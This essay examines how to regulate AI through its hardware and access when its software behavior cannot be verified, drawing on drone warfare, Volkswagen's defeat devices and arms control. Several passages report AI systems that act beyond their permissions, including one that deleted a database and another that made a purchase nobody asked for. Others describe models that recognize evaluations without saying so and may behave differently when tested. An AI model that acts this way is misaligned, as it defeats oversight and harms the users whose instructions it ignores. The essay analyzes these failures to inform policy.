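# Regulating AI by its hardware and access when its behavior cannot be verified

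## What a rule can target: behavior, equipment or access

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to what a system does, or to the equipment and access it has, such as motors, weapons, computer chips, network connections and passwords. The difference matters because, after an inspector has left, a technician can change a machine's behavior in minutes through its software, without touching any part the inspector looked at. Adding a gun or swapping a chip usually takes longer and leaves visible evidence. Regulators of AI now face this problem, which has already arisen in arms control, export law and machine safety.

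A small drone carrying only a battery, a camera and a radio is a camera platform. Adding an explosive charge makes it a weapon that a pilot can control remotely by watching the video feed. Loading software that picks out targets in the camera image and steers toward them turns the same armed drone into an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on the attack.

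An inspector has a fair chance of telling a camera drone from an armed one. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists the outward signs that an uncrewed vehicle can carry weapons: bomb bays, machine guns, and hard points, which are the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold a bomb or missile. Inspectors on site can check that these are absent, although on a very small drone the fitting may be only a clip, which makes the evidence weaker. Telling a remotely controlled weapon from an autonomous one is much harder, because the same hardware can serve as either and only the control software differs. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) adds that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that otherwise takes remote commands. A working paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) makes the same point about weapons that already find, track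 and rank targets and need only human approval to attack, since a software switch could remove the need for approval.

Components still give partial evidence. Kallenborn argues that if a drone has no means of receiving remote commands, it is a strong sign that it operated autonomously. The lack of a chip designed for AI is a strong sign that it could not have. The presence of such a chip is only weak evidence of autonomy, because the same chip can improve the guidance of a drone whose pilot picks every target. Drones with both a radio link and an AI computer are therefore hard to classify, and manufacturers already sell them. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) describes the Kolibri 10 Advance, a Ukrainian attack drone with an add-on guidance module. Once the drone has locked on to a target, the module can finish the attack even if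 Russian jamming cuts the operator's link. A person still decides on the attack, so the drone falls outside the definition above. But its casing would not show whether another version of the software left that decision to the module.

Both Russia and Ukraine now use AI-powered drones, as Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, and one Russian attack shows what investigators can learn from a wreck. On July 6, 2026, a cheap, mass-produced Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, operators sent the drone toward the station and its onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained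 small Nvidia computers and no radio antennas. The missing antenna alone proved little, since a drone can fly to preset coordinates with decades-old technology. The stronger evidence was the code, which showed what objects the software would attack and which Ukrainian officials could read because the computer was not encrypted. The account comes from one side in a war, though the physical finds are specific. An inspector visiting a depot before the attack could not have counted on having a wreck to examine or an unencrypted computer to read.

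### Models, weights, agents and devices

Programmers write the rules of many automated systems line by line. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls these hand-coded systems and gives rule-based benefit administration as the standard example. A trained model gets its rules from data instead. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit. Engineers measure the computing work this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

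A model's weights are stored in a file that people can copy, delete or replace like any other. A model that recognizes propane tanks and one that recognizes ambulances could be stored in the same kind of file on the same circuit board. The weights don't fully determine what a system can do. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use "AI system" for the model together with the standing instructions and databases that its developers attach to it. In their example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks might acquire some, with no change to its weights, when a developer puts the manual for an attack program into its instructions.

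An agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. An actuator is a part that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, a valve or the release catch under a drone. Firmware is software stored in a device to run its hardware, such as the code that controls how fast a drone's motors spin. An update replaces software or firmware with another version, often over a network and without anyone opening the case. A top speed set in firmware can therefore look like a fixed property of the machine but be as easy to change as any other program.

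### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI risk, provides a more exact vocabulary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They took several of their terms from Sharkey and colleagues.

A *capability* is a behavior that a system can perform when someone draws out its best performance and gives it enough resources. A *propensity* is a behavior that it tends to show in real use. Many chatbots have the capability to produce abusive text but a propensity to refuse. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. A *permission* is an authorization that sets how far the system may use an affordance. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system may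 be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, and it can't use the permission until someone supplies the connection.

Removing an affordance and withdrawing a permission can have the same effect when everything works, but they fail differently. A system with no connection to the site cannot post, whatever its software does. If the system is connected but lacks permission to post, blocking it depends on an access control, which is usually software and can fail.

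Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do in principle from what it can do now. A model may be able to browse the web in principle but unable to do so today because it has no internet access. With access, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers could also find an online calculator to do it. One affordance leads to others, so a list of what a system has at the start will understate what it can get. This is the reason for using a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits the files, networks and other programs a program can reach.

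The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) applied it to the design of technology. For Gaver, an affordance depends on both the object and the actor, so a cat door affords passage to a cat but not to a person. It also exists whether or not anyone notices it. A pit covered by brush, for example, still affords falling. Gaver calls an affordance hidden when nothing perceptible reveals it, and false when appearances suggest an action that is not possible. In an inspection, a network port missing from the operator's inventory is a hidden affordance, still open to an agent that finds it. A drone antenna wired to nothing is a false one, and might persuade an inspector that a human pilot controls the drone.

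Researchers do not yet use "affordance" and "capability" consistently. Rystrøm and colleagues use "affordances" for what an AI system offers the officials who use it, so the actor is a person and the AI is part of the environment. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classifies a system's components and design as affordances, and executing code or altering an agent's permissions as capabilities. Stix and colleagues' definitions suit the regulation of equipment and access better, because they separate what is inside the system from what someone has made available to it. This separation is also why Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what systems can reach, since experts do not yet agree on which capabilities would make loss of control possible, or at what level.

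### Four targets for a rule

Lawmakers can aim a rule at a system's behavior, its equipment, its access or the outcome of its use. Existing law has examples of each.

A behavior rule governs what a system does or decides. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI such as a chatbot, according to *Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025). An official can open a conversation and look for the notice, but this shows only that one version of the chatbot gave the notice in one conversation. The main weakness of behavior rules in general is that such a test doesn't show what the system will do in all later use.

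Equipment rules apply to physical things, whatever software runs on them. A limit of this kind is called a hardware limit. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, capped the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons. The Vienna Document, a military transparency agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, was still valid when Altmann wrote in 2024. Under both agreements, states exchanged photographs of their major weapon types and details such as the caliber of a tank's main gun. Inspectors can check a gun barrel against a photograph, but they have no comparable way to check a tank's software against a description of it.

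An access rule limits what a system can reach or what authority its operator may give it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A bank's software may still calculate a credit score, but, with some exceptions, it may not refuse someone credit based on that score with no person involved. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (a revision of a 2019 paper titled *A legal definition of AI*) illustrates the idea with two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy products. Even if the two programs are similar, the power to buy makes the second one riskier.

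Outcome rules base duties on what happened. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which, Stix and colleagues note, include loss of control. Regulators can apply such a rule without inspecting the software beforehand, but only after something has gone wrong, and someone still has to define the outcome. Stix and colleagues examined 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature and found only 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. They also describe an AI system that deleted a database after being told not to modify the code, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. They class both as minor deviations that fall short of loss of control, though a legislature could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

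A government that wanted to regulate the small drone could write a rule of each kind:

| Target | Possible rule | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | No attack without a person's decision | The software as it ran during the attack, or a trustworthy record of the attack |
| Equipment | No fittings for weapons | The drone itself |
| Access | No arming code on board; a commander holds it | Custody of the code, and proof that the lock works |
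| Outcome | The state that launched the drone answers for civilians killed | The casualties, and wreckage that identifies the owner |

The last column concerns verification, which means checking that someone is following a rule, using evidence they cannot easily fake. A device can contribute evidence through attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what it is or what it is running. The statement is only as reliable as the device's protection against tampering by its owner.

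### Defining the scope of a rule by physical ability

Lawmakers must first define which systems a rule covers. Schuett argues that they should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to do so, because every definition of it is vague and includes systems, such as game-playing programs, that need no regulation. Schuett proposes that lawmakers instead start from the risks they want to reduce and define the rule's scope by the main causes of those risks: how developers built a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. One such ability is physical interaction, which Schuett defines as using sensors to perceive the physical environment and effectors (essentially actuators) to manipulate it. Schuett reasons that only a system with a body can directly injure someone or damage property.

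Schuett tests such definitions against six requirements and finds that abilities do well on four: they are precise, understandable, practical to apply and likely to survive technical change. But they are over-inclusive, because they cover harmless equipment and uses along with dangerous ones. A rule for machines that manipulate their surroundings would cover both a vending machine and an industrial robot, though only the robot is likely to injure someone. Abilities are also under-inclusive, because no single ability accounts for all the relevant risk. The same rule would miss an agent that empties a bank account, since it has no effectors. Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, such as a particular use with a particular way of building the system.

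The proposal may be less precise than claimed. Schuett treats the ability as something a system either has or lacks, but the camera drone is hard to classify. Its rotors can cut a bystander, yet it picks nothing up and moves nothing except itself. The proposal is still useful because the ability depends on hardware that a person can look at, count and remove. Schuett calls the ability a capability, but in the terms of Stix and colleagues, a robotic hand is an affordance, meaning something available to the system. Tomić and Štimac also want lawmakers to define AI by stable features, and they choose the decision model, the data and the interface. Every AI system will have those three parts for the foreseeable future, but their contents can change overnight.

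Physical equipment changes more slowly than an AI system's behavior, but in a rule about AI it is usually a proxy, a measurable thing that lawmakers regulate in place of the thing that matters. How good a proxy it is depends partly on conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn a permitted system into a forbidden one. A remotely controlled drone with a suitable computer on board may need only a software upload to become autonomous. Turning a camera drone into a weapon requires an explosive charge and a way to carry it, which in a war zone may not take much longer. A ban on every drone able to lift a charge would also cover drones that film crops and search for missing hikers. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when to limit the motors, weapons, chips, network connections and passwords available to an AI system, and when to regulate what the system does with them.

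## Why software behavior is hard to confirm in advance

Limits on an AI system's hardware and access matter most when nobody can establish in advance how the system will behave. Four obstacles can make this difficult for a regulator. The owner may change the software after the check (change) or refuse to show it (secrecy). Evaluators may be unable to determine a trained model's behavior from its weights, and have to rely on tests of a limited number of situations (opacity). The system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use (test recognition). These obstacles rarely apply equally. An elevator's control program, for example, is readable and seldom changes, though its manufacturer may keep it secret.

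### Change: new software after the inspection

Altmann calls confirmation in advance "virtually impossible", because even if a state lets inspectors read an uncrewed weapon's control program and they find no code for autonomous attack, the state could soon upload a version that contains it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to military AI in general, because updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile or nuclear enrichment plant. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal points out that a country could legally import a remotely controlled combat aircraft and then make it autonomous with new software.

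An army could write new targeting software and do much of the testing in a laboratory before an inspection, then store the finished program and load it onto thousands of weapons the day after. The conversion time that matters to a rival would then be only the time the upload takes. Loading untested software would be reckless, however, and exercises to test it might attract attention.

Lamberth and Scharre describe two technical remedies. Inspectors could install devices on military systems that alert them to any change in the software. This would require better technology, and states would have to accept permanent monitoring. A routine software improvement just before a conflict might also set off an alert that other states read as cheating. The alternative is to put the approved code in read-only memory or build it into a chip designed for that one function. An inspector would then only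 need to check that the chip had not been replaced, but the owner could no longer repair a fault in the code without replacing the chip.

Freezing a trained model's weights would not be enough, as Sharkey and colleagues' example of the attack manual showed. The freeze would also have to cover the standing instructions and databases, which change every day in many products.

### Secrecy: code that owners will not show

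Altmann says armed forces would see software inspection as much too intrusive. Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quoted by FlightGlobal, says it is hard or impossible to share a weapon's code without revealing its technical specifications. Arms control in general has this problem, since the openness that reassures one side can also show it where the other is weak. The problem is worse with software because an inspector who reads a drone's targeting code might learn what camouflage would fool it, which is more sensitive than the number of tanks a side has.

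Secrecy is partly a political choice, however. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear sites, and that future techniques might verify how a program behaves without revealing private information. Such techniques would make inspection easier to accept, but the owner could still replace the program after an inspection.

Developers of commercial models hold back some evidence for privacy reasons. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence about model behavior comes from real conversations, which outside evaluators generally cannot see. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much accuracy outsiders lose without them. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the results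 to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. Forecasts from recent private conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, while forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44. Outsiders can therefore learn something useful about chatbots without the private data, though the comparison did not cover agents that use many tools.

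Publishing a model's weights lets anyone examine them but makes changes to the model harder to control, because anyone who downloads the file can remove most of the trained safeguards with a little further training.

### Opacity: weights are not rules

When programmers write a rule by hand, an analyst can look for it in the code. A large trained model has billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "do not attack ambulances". Researchers can find some meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity, but they cannot yet translate all of that activity into a list of what the model will do. Evaluators therefore run the model in chosen situations and infer how it will behave in others.

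That inference can fail even when the model and the facts stay the same. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models that accept both images and text, using eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene, such as an order to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface was a child's toy box. The settings ranged from the simplest, where the model answered a chat question about what a robot should do, to the most realistic, where it controlled a simulated robot arm step by step. The information that revealed the danger was available in every setting.

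The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it rose from 2% to 80%. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the models had pointed out the danger before acting, so ignorance was not the main cause and a written exam on household hazards would have missed the problem.

The increase came entirely from the three models with published weights. The three closed models showed no measurable rise, and the two made by OpenAI stayed at or below 10% in every setting. Chat tests therefore predicted robot behavior reasonably well for some models and very poorly for others, and an evaluator could not have known which without also running the robot test. The study used eleven tasks and a simulated arm, so it cannot give accident rates for real kitchens, but it does show that a safety result from one interface may not carry over to another.

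### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n tests without a failure. For large n, this rate is very close to 3/n.

After 30,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, 30,000 tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. A system that takes a million actions a day could pass all these tests and still fail about 100 times a day.

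| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures still possible at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. Whether 100 failures a day would matter depends on what the system has access to. A spam filter that misplaces 100 messages in a million works well, but few people would accept a system that wrongly released 100 weapons.

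The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. A large number of tests can include few independent ones. Asking one question in a thousand slightly different wordings gives much less information than asking a thousand unrelated questions. For this reason, Alt, who ran 11,480 episodes, based the main statistical comparisons on the eleven tasks.

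The bound from testing no longer applies when the software changes, because the tests were of a different program, or when the software is used differently. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They warn against assuming that their forecasts are robust to "step-changes in model affordances". If a developer connects a well-tested chatbot to a bank account, its past record is little help in judging the new risk, even though the model's weights are the same.

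Forecasts of common misbehavior are nevertheless becoming useful. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Rare disasters are harder to forecast, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

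OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without the user's approval. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags. At a million similar tasks a day, Astra's rate would still produce about 630 flags daily. In a separate test, Astra attacked neither of two services that OpenAI had planted as forbidden shortcuts, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

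### Test recognition: Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators measured car emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car had to follow a published schedule of speeds. One American schedule takes 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the schedule was published, independent laboratories could repeat the test, but manufacturers also knew exactly what a test looked like.

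In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out from the firmware how Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized an emissions test. The engine's control unit compared the distance covered since the engine started with upper and lower limits for each moment of a known test. If the distance fell outside those limits, the car was probably on a road, and the software weakened some of the emission controls. Volkswagen had a reason to weaken them because they reduced performance and wore out parts. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, while the rules required 120,000.

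Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software, known as a defeat device, that turned on full emissions controls only during tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought a civil case over about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars with 2.0-liter engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. By then, the EPA had added screening for defeat devices to its oversight of manufacturers.

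Outsiders also could not see Volkswagen's code, and the company kept revising it. Firmware from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating the cars, added a check of the steering wheel's angle. This makes sense as a clue that a car is being tested, because a driver on rollers doesn't need to steer.

The deception left traces in the code. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches firmware for comparisons with known test schedules, and it found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions. They relied partly on engineering documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts, and their program detects only this type of device. They found another type by hand in a Fiat 500X, which changed how it cleaned its exhaust once a timer reached 1,600 seconds, about the length of a standard test.

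### Test recognition: AI models

Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests using code that someone had to write, so analysts could find the code and prosecutors could pursue the people responsible. An AI model can learn during training to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and that distinction is then encoded somewhere in the model's weights.

Recent models are often good at recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the records of earlier sessions and asked whether each was a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of standard test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it does.

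A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what it has noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes UK AI Security Institute findings on two Anthropic models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned the test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness of evaluation that it does not always put into words.

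*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with published weights and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary chats better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test. If the models do recognize tests, an evaluator who reads only their answers would usually miss it.

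The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier experiments in which the rate of covert actions changed when researchers inserted thoughts about evaluation into a model's reasoning or removed them. Astra's results point the other way. In simulated coding tasks, it behaved better than its predecessor but also showed signs of suspecting a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks against 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, though unvoiced suspicion could account for some of that difference.

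More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues built their simulations from real conversations, the model classified only 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for actual conversations. Realism is harder to achieve for agents because the evaluator has to imitate the files and services they work with. If a model detects a test, a failure is still informative, but a pass is weaker evidence. Such a pass also doesn't fit the failure-rate calculation, which assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

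### Rice's theorem and its limits

Analysts caught the defeat devices by reading code, but no tool can reliably check every program for every forbidden behavior. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

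No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send the command to fire a weapon. If a checker could do this, it could also tell whether any harmless program P, one that never sends the command itself, finishes or runs forever. A programmer could write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends the command. The new program would send the command exactly when P finishes, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this in general.

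Rice's theorem shows that no single method can verify the behavior of every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. A checker can be useful even if it sometimes answers "unknown", and a regulator can require developers to write programs in a restricted style that a checker can handle. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real device has. A neural network that performs a fixed number of steps on each image always finishes, so in principle someone could test it on every possible image. The practical obstacle is the number of images, which is about 10^24,082 even for gray images of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades.

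### Which systems regulators can pin down

For small programs, mathematical proof can replace testing. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had some 200,000 lines. The proof covers every possible input, but it assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the specification describes the right behavior. Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks with a few hundred artificial neurons, for a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Large language models are much larger, and nobody has a formal specification of "do no harm" to check them against. Engineers can still put a small proven program between a large unproven model and a motor to block commands above a set speed.

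A proof or test result applies only to the version examined, and digital signatures help to keep that version in place. The developer signs the approved file with a secret key, and the device runs only files with a valid signature. Attestation lets an outsider confirm which version is running. Both methods identify software but don't show how it will behave. Volkswagen's defeat device, for example, was genuine factory software, so its signature would have been valid. If a weapon's owner also holds the signing key, the owner can approve a forbidden version. Requiring a second signature from the inspector would prevent this, if the hardware resists tampering.

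United Nations Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to protect software updates against tampering and to keep records of which versions they install. Before each release, the carmaker must assess whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to them. Inspectors can use software identification numbers to compare the version in a car with the approved one.

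The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices, including software, before they are made. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer may submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks they bring. The maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided its accuracy stays above a stated level. It could not use the same plan to start diagnosing tumors. Earlier test results may not apply to changed software, so the plan makes new tests a condition of each change.

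Both systems depend on a regulator with legal power over a known manufacturer, including the power to demand records and punish false ones. No inspector has comparable power over a rival's army. Altmann therefore gives up on confirming a weapon's behavior in advance and proposes recording attacks so they can be checked later.

Regulators can confirm software's behavior well enough when its task is narrow, it stays fixed between checks and its owner has to cooperate. Brake controllers, infusion pumps and programs that read one kind of scan can meet these conditions. For spam filters and other systems whose individual mistakes do little harm, users need only a measured failure rate. Behavior is much harder to guarantee for a general-purpose agent whose tools change every week, or for any system in which one failure in many millions of actions would be a catastrophe. No advance check of the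 software is enough by itself for an armed drone controlled by an adversary.

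## The argument for limiting hardware, premise by premise

States could agree to limit a weapon's physical characteristics when inspectors cannot establish what its software will do. Lamberth and Scharre proposed this for military AI in 2023. The limits would apply only to characteristics that outsiders can see and owners cannot quickly change, such as size, weight, power, endurance, payload and warhead. Each state could still choose its own sensors, chips and software. For example, states that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones without having to determine which ones were autonomous.

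The argument's precedent is a group of Cold War treaties. Governments were worried about nuclear warheads, but the treaties limited whole classes of missile because a rule that covered only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to check. The drawback was that the limits also covered some missiles with conventional warheads.

Lamberth and Scharre only sketch the argument. Written out, it has five premises:

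1. The harm requires a particular affordance, such as a warhead or a motor.
2. Inspectors can observe that affordance more easily than they can observe software.
3. Adding the affordance takes longer than other parties need to detect the violation and respond.
4. A violator has few substitutes for the affordance.
5. The harmless uses that the limit prevents are worth less than the harm it avoids.

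Each premise can be partly true, and a limit that only makes an attack slower or more expensive may still be worth having. But if any premise is plainly false in some case, the argument fails in that case. For instance, removing a drone's motor does not prevent harm that needs no motor.

### Harm through words and harm through laboratories

A drone with no explosive cannot blow up a fuel tank, whatever its software does. It is less obvious what to remove from a system that acts only through words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics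 and spent about eight paid hours on research, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

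The AI needed a channel to the people it was persuading, but no motor or weapon. Hackenburg and colleagues note that login and identity checks on messaging platforms restrict whom an AI can reach. The speed of the channel mattered too. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

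A messaging platform could therefore remove the AI's advantage within each conversation by capping the length and speed of messages, without knowing anything about the model. The cap would not stop an operator from running a million such conversations at once, each about as persuasive as one with an elite debater. It might not need to, because the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. Persuasion does need an affordance, which is a text channel to the public. But limiting that channel would also burden lawful chatbots, and it might not stop persuaders, who could move to another platform.

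Biological weapons fit the argument better, because a design for a virus can't infect anyone until someone makes it. One physical step in making it is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA with a chosen sequence. In 2018, Canadian virologists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A company can refuse a suspicious order whether a person or an AI designed the sequence.

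However, this control is only partly physical. Software compares the sequences, so a customer who disguises one may get it through, and a laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer doesn't have to place an order. Synthesis is also only one of several steps. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) lists others: obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the finished agent. An AI model can advise on all of these, but someone still has to carry them out with laboratory equipment.

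### Telling military from civilian equipment

Equipment is easier to see than software, but its purpose may be just as hard to judge. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses, but not others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, production or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs.

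When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation. When integration is high, a close look reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover. An inspector in a drone factory, for example, could learn about the weak points of other military drones and about the power systems of commercial ones. Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Main obstacle to an agreement | Examples |
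|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Neither detection nor secrecy | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Detecting violations | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Protecting other secrets | Warships, tanks, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Both | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral.

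Military and space rockets became easier to tell apart around 1970. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors at both kinds of facility, and the Soviets refused. Over the following years, military missiles moved into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept launching from well-known sites. By the arms talks of the 1970s, the Americans had stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

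By contrast, three rounds of American-Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to sabotage it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they had trouble working out how to prove that it was. Inspections might have helped, but by 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that they would expose too much about other American space systems.

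Civilian and military nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as civilian and military spacecraft, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States nevertheless accepted intrusive international inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activities, so an inspector there learns little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to secrets about nuclear technology.

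The results deserve some caution because Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies knowing which negotiations had succeeded, and only two episodes fall in the most favorable category. *Dual Use Deception* attributes its best example, the missile agreements of the 1970s, mainly to the rockets, but an earlier article by Vaynman and Andrew Coe attributed them to better spy satellites. Political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

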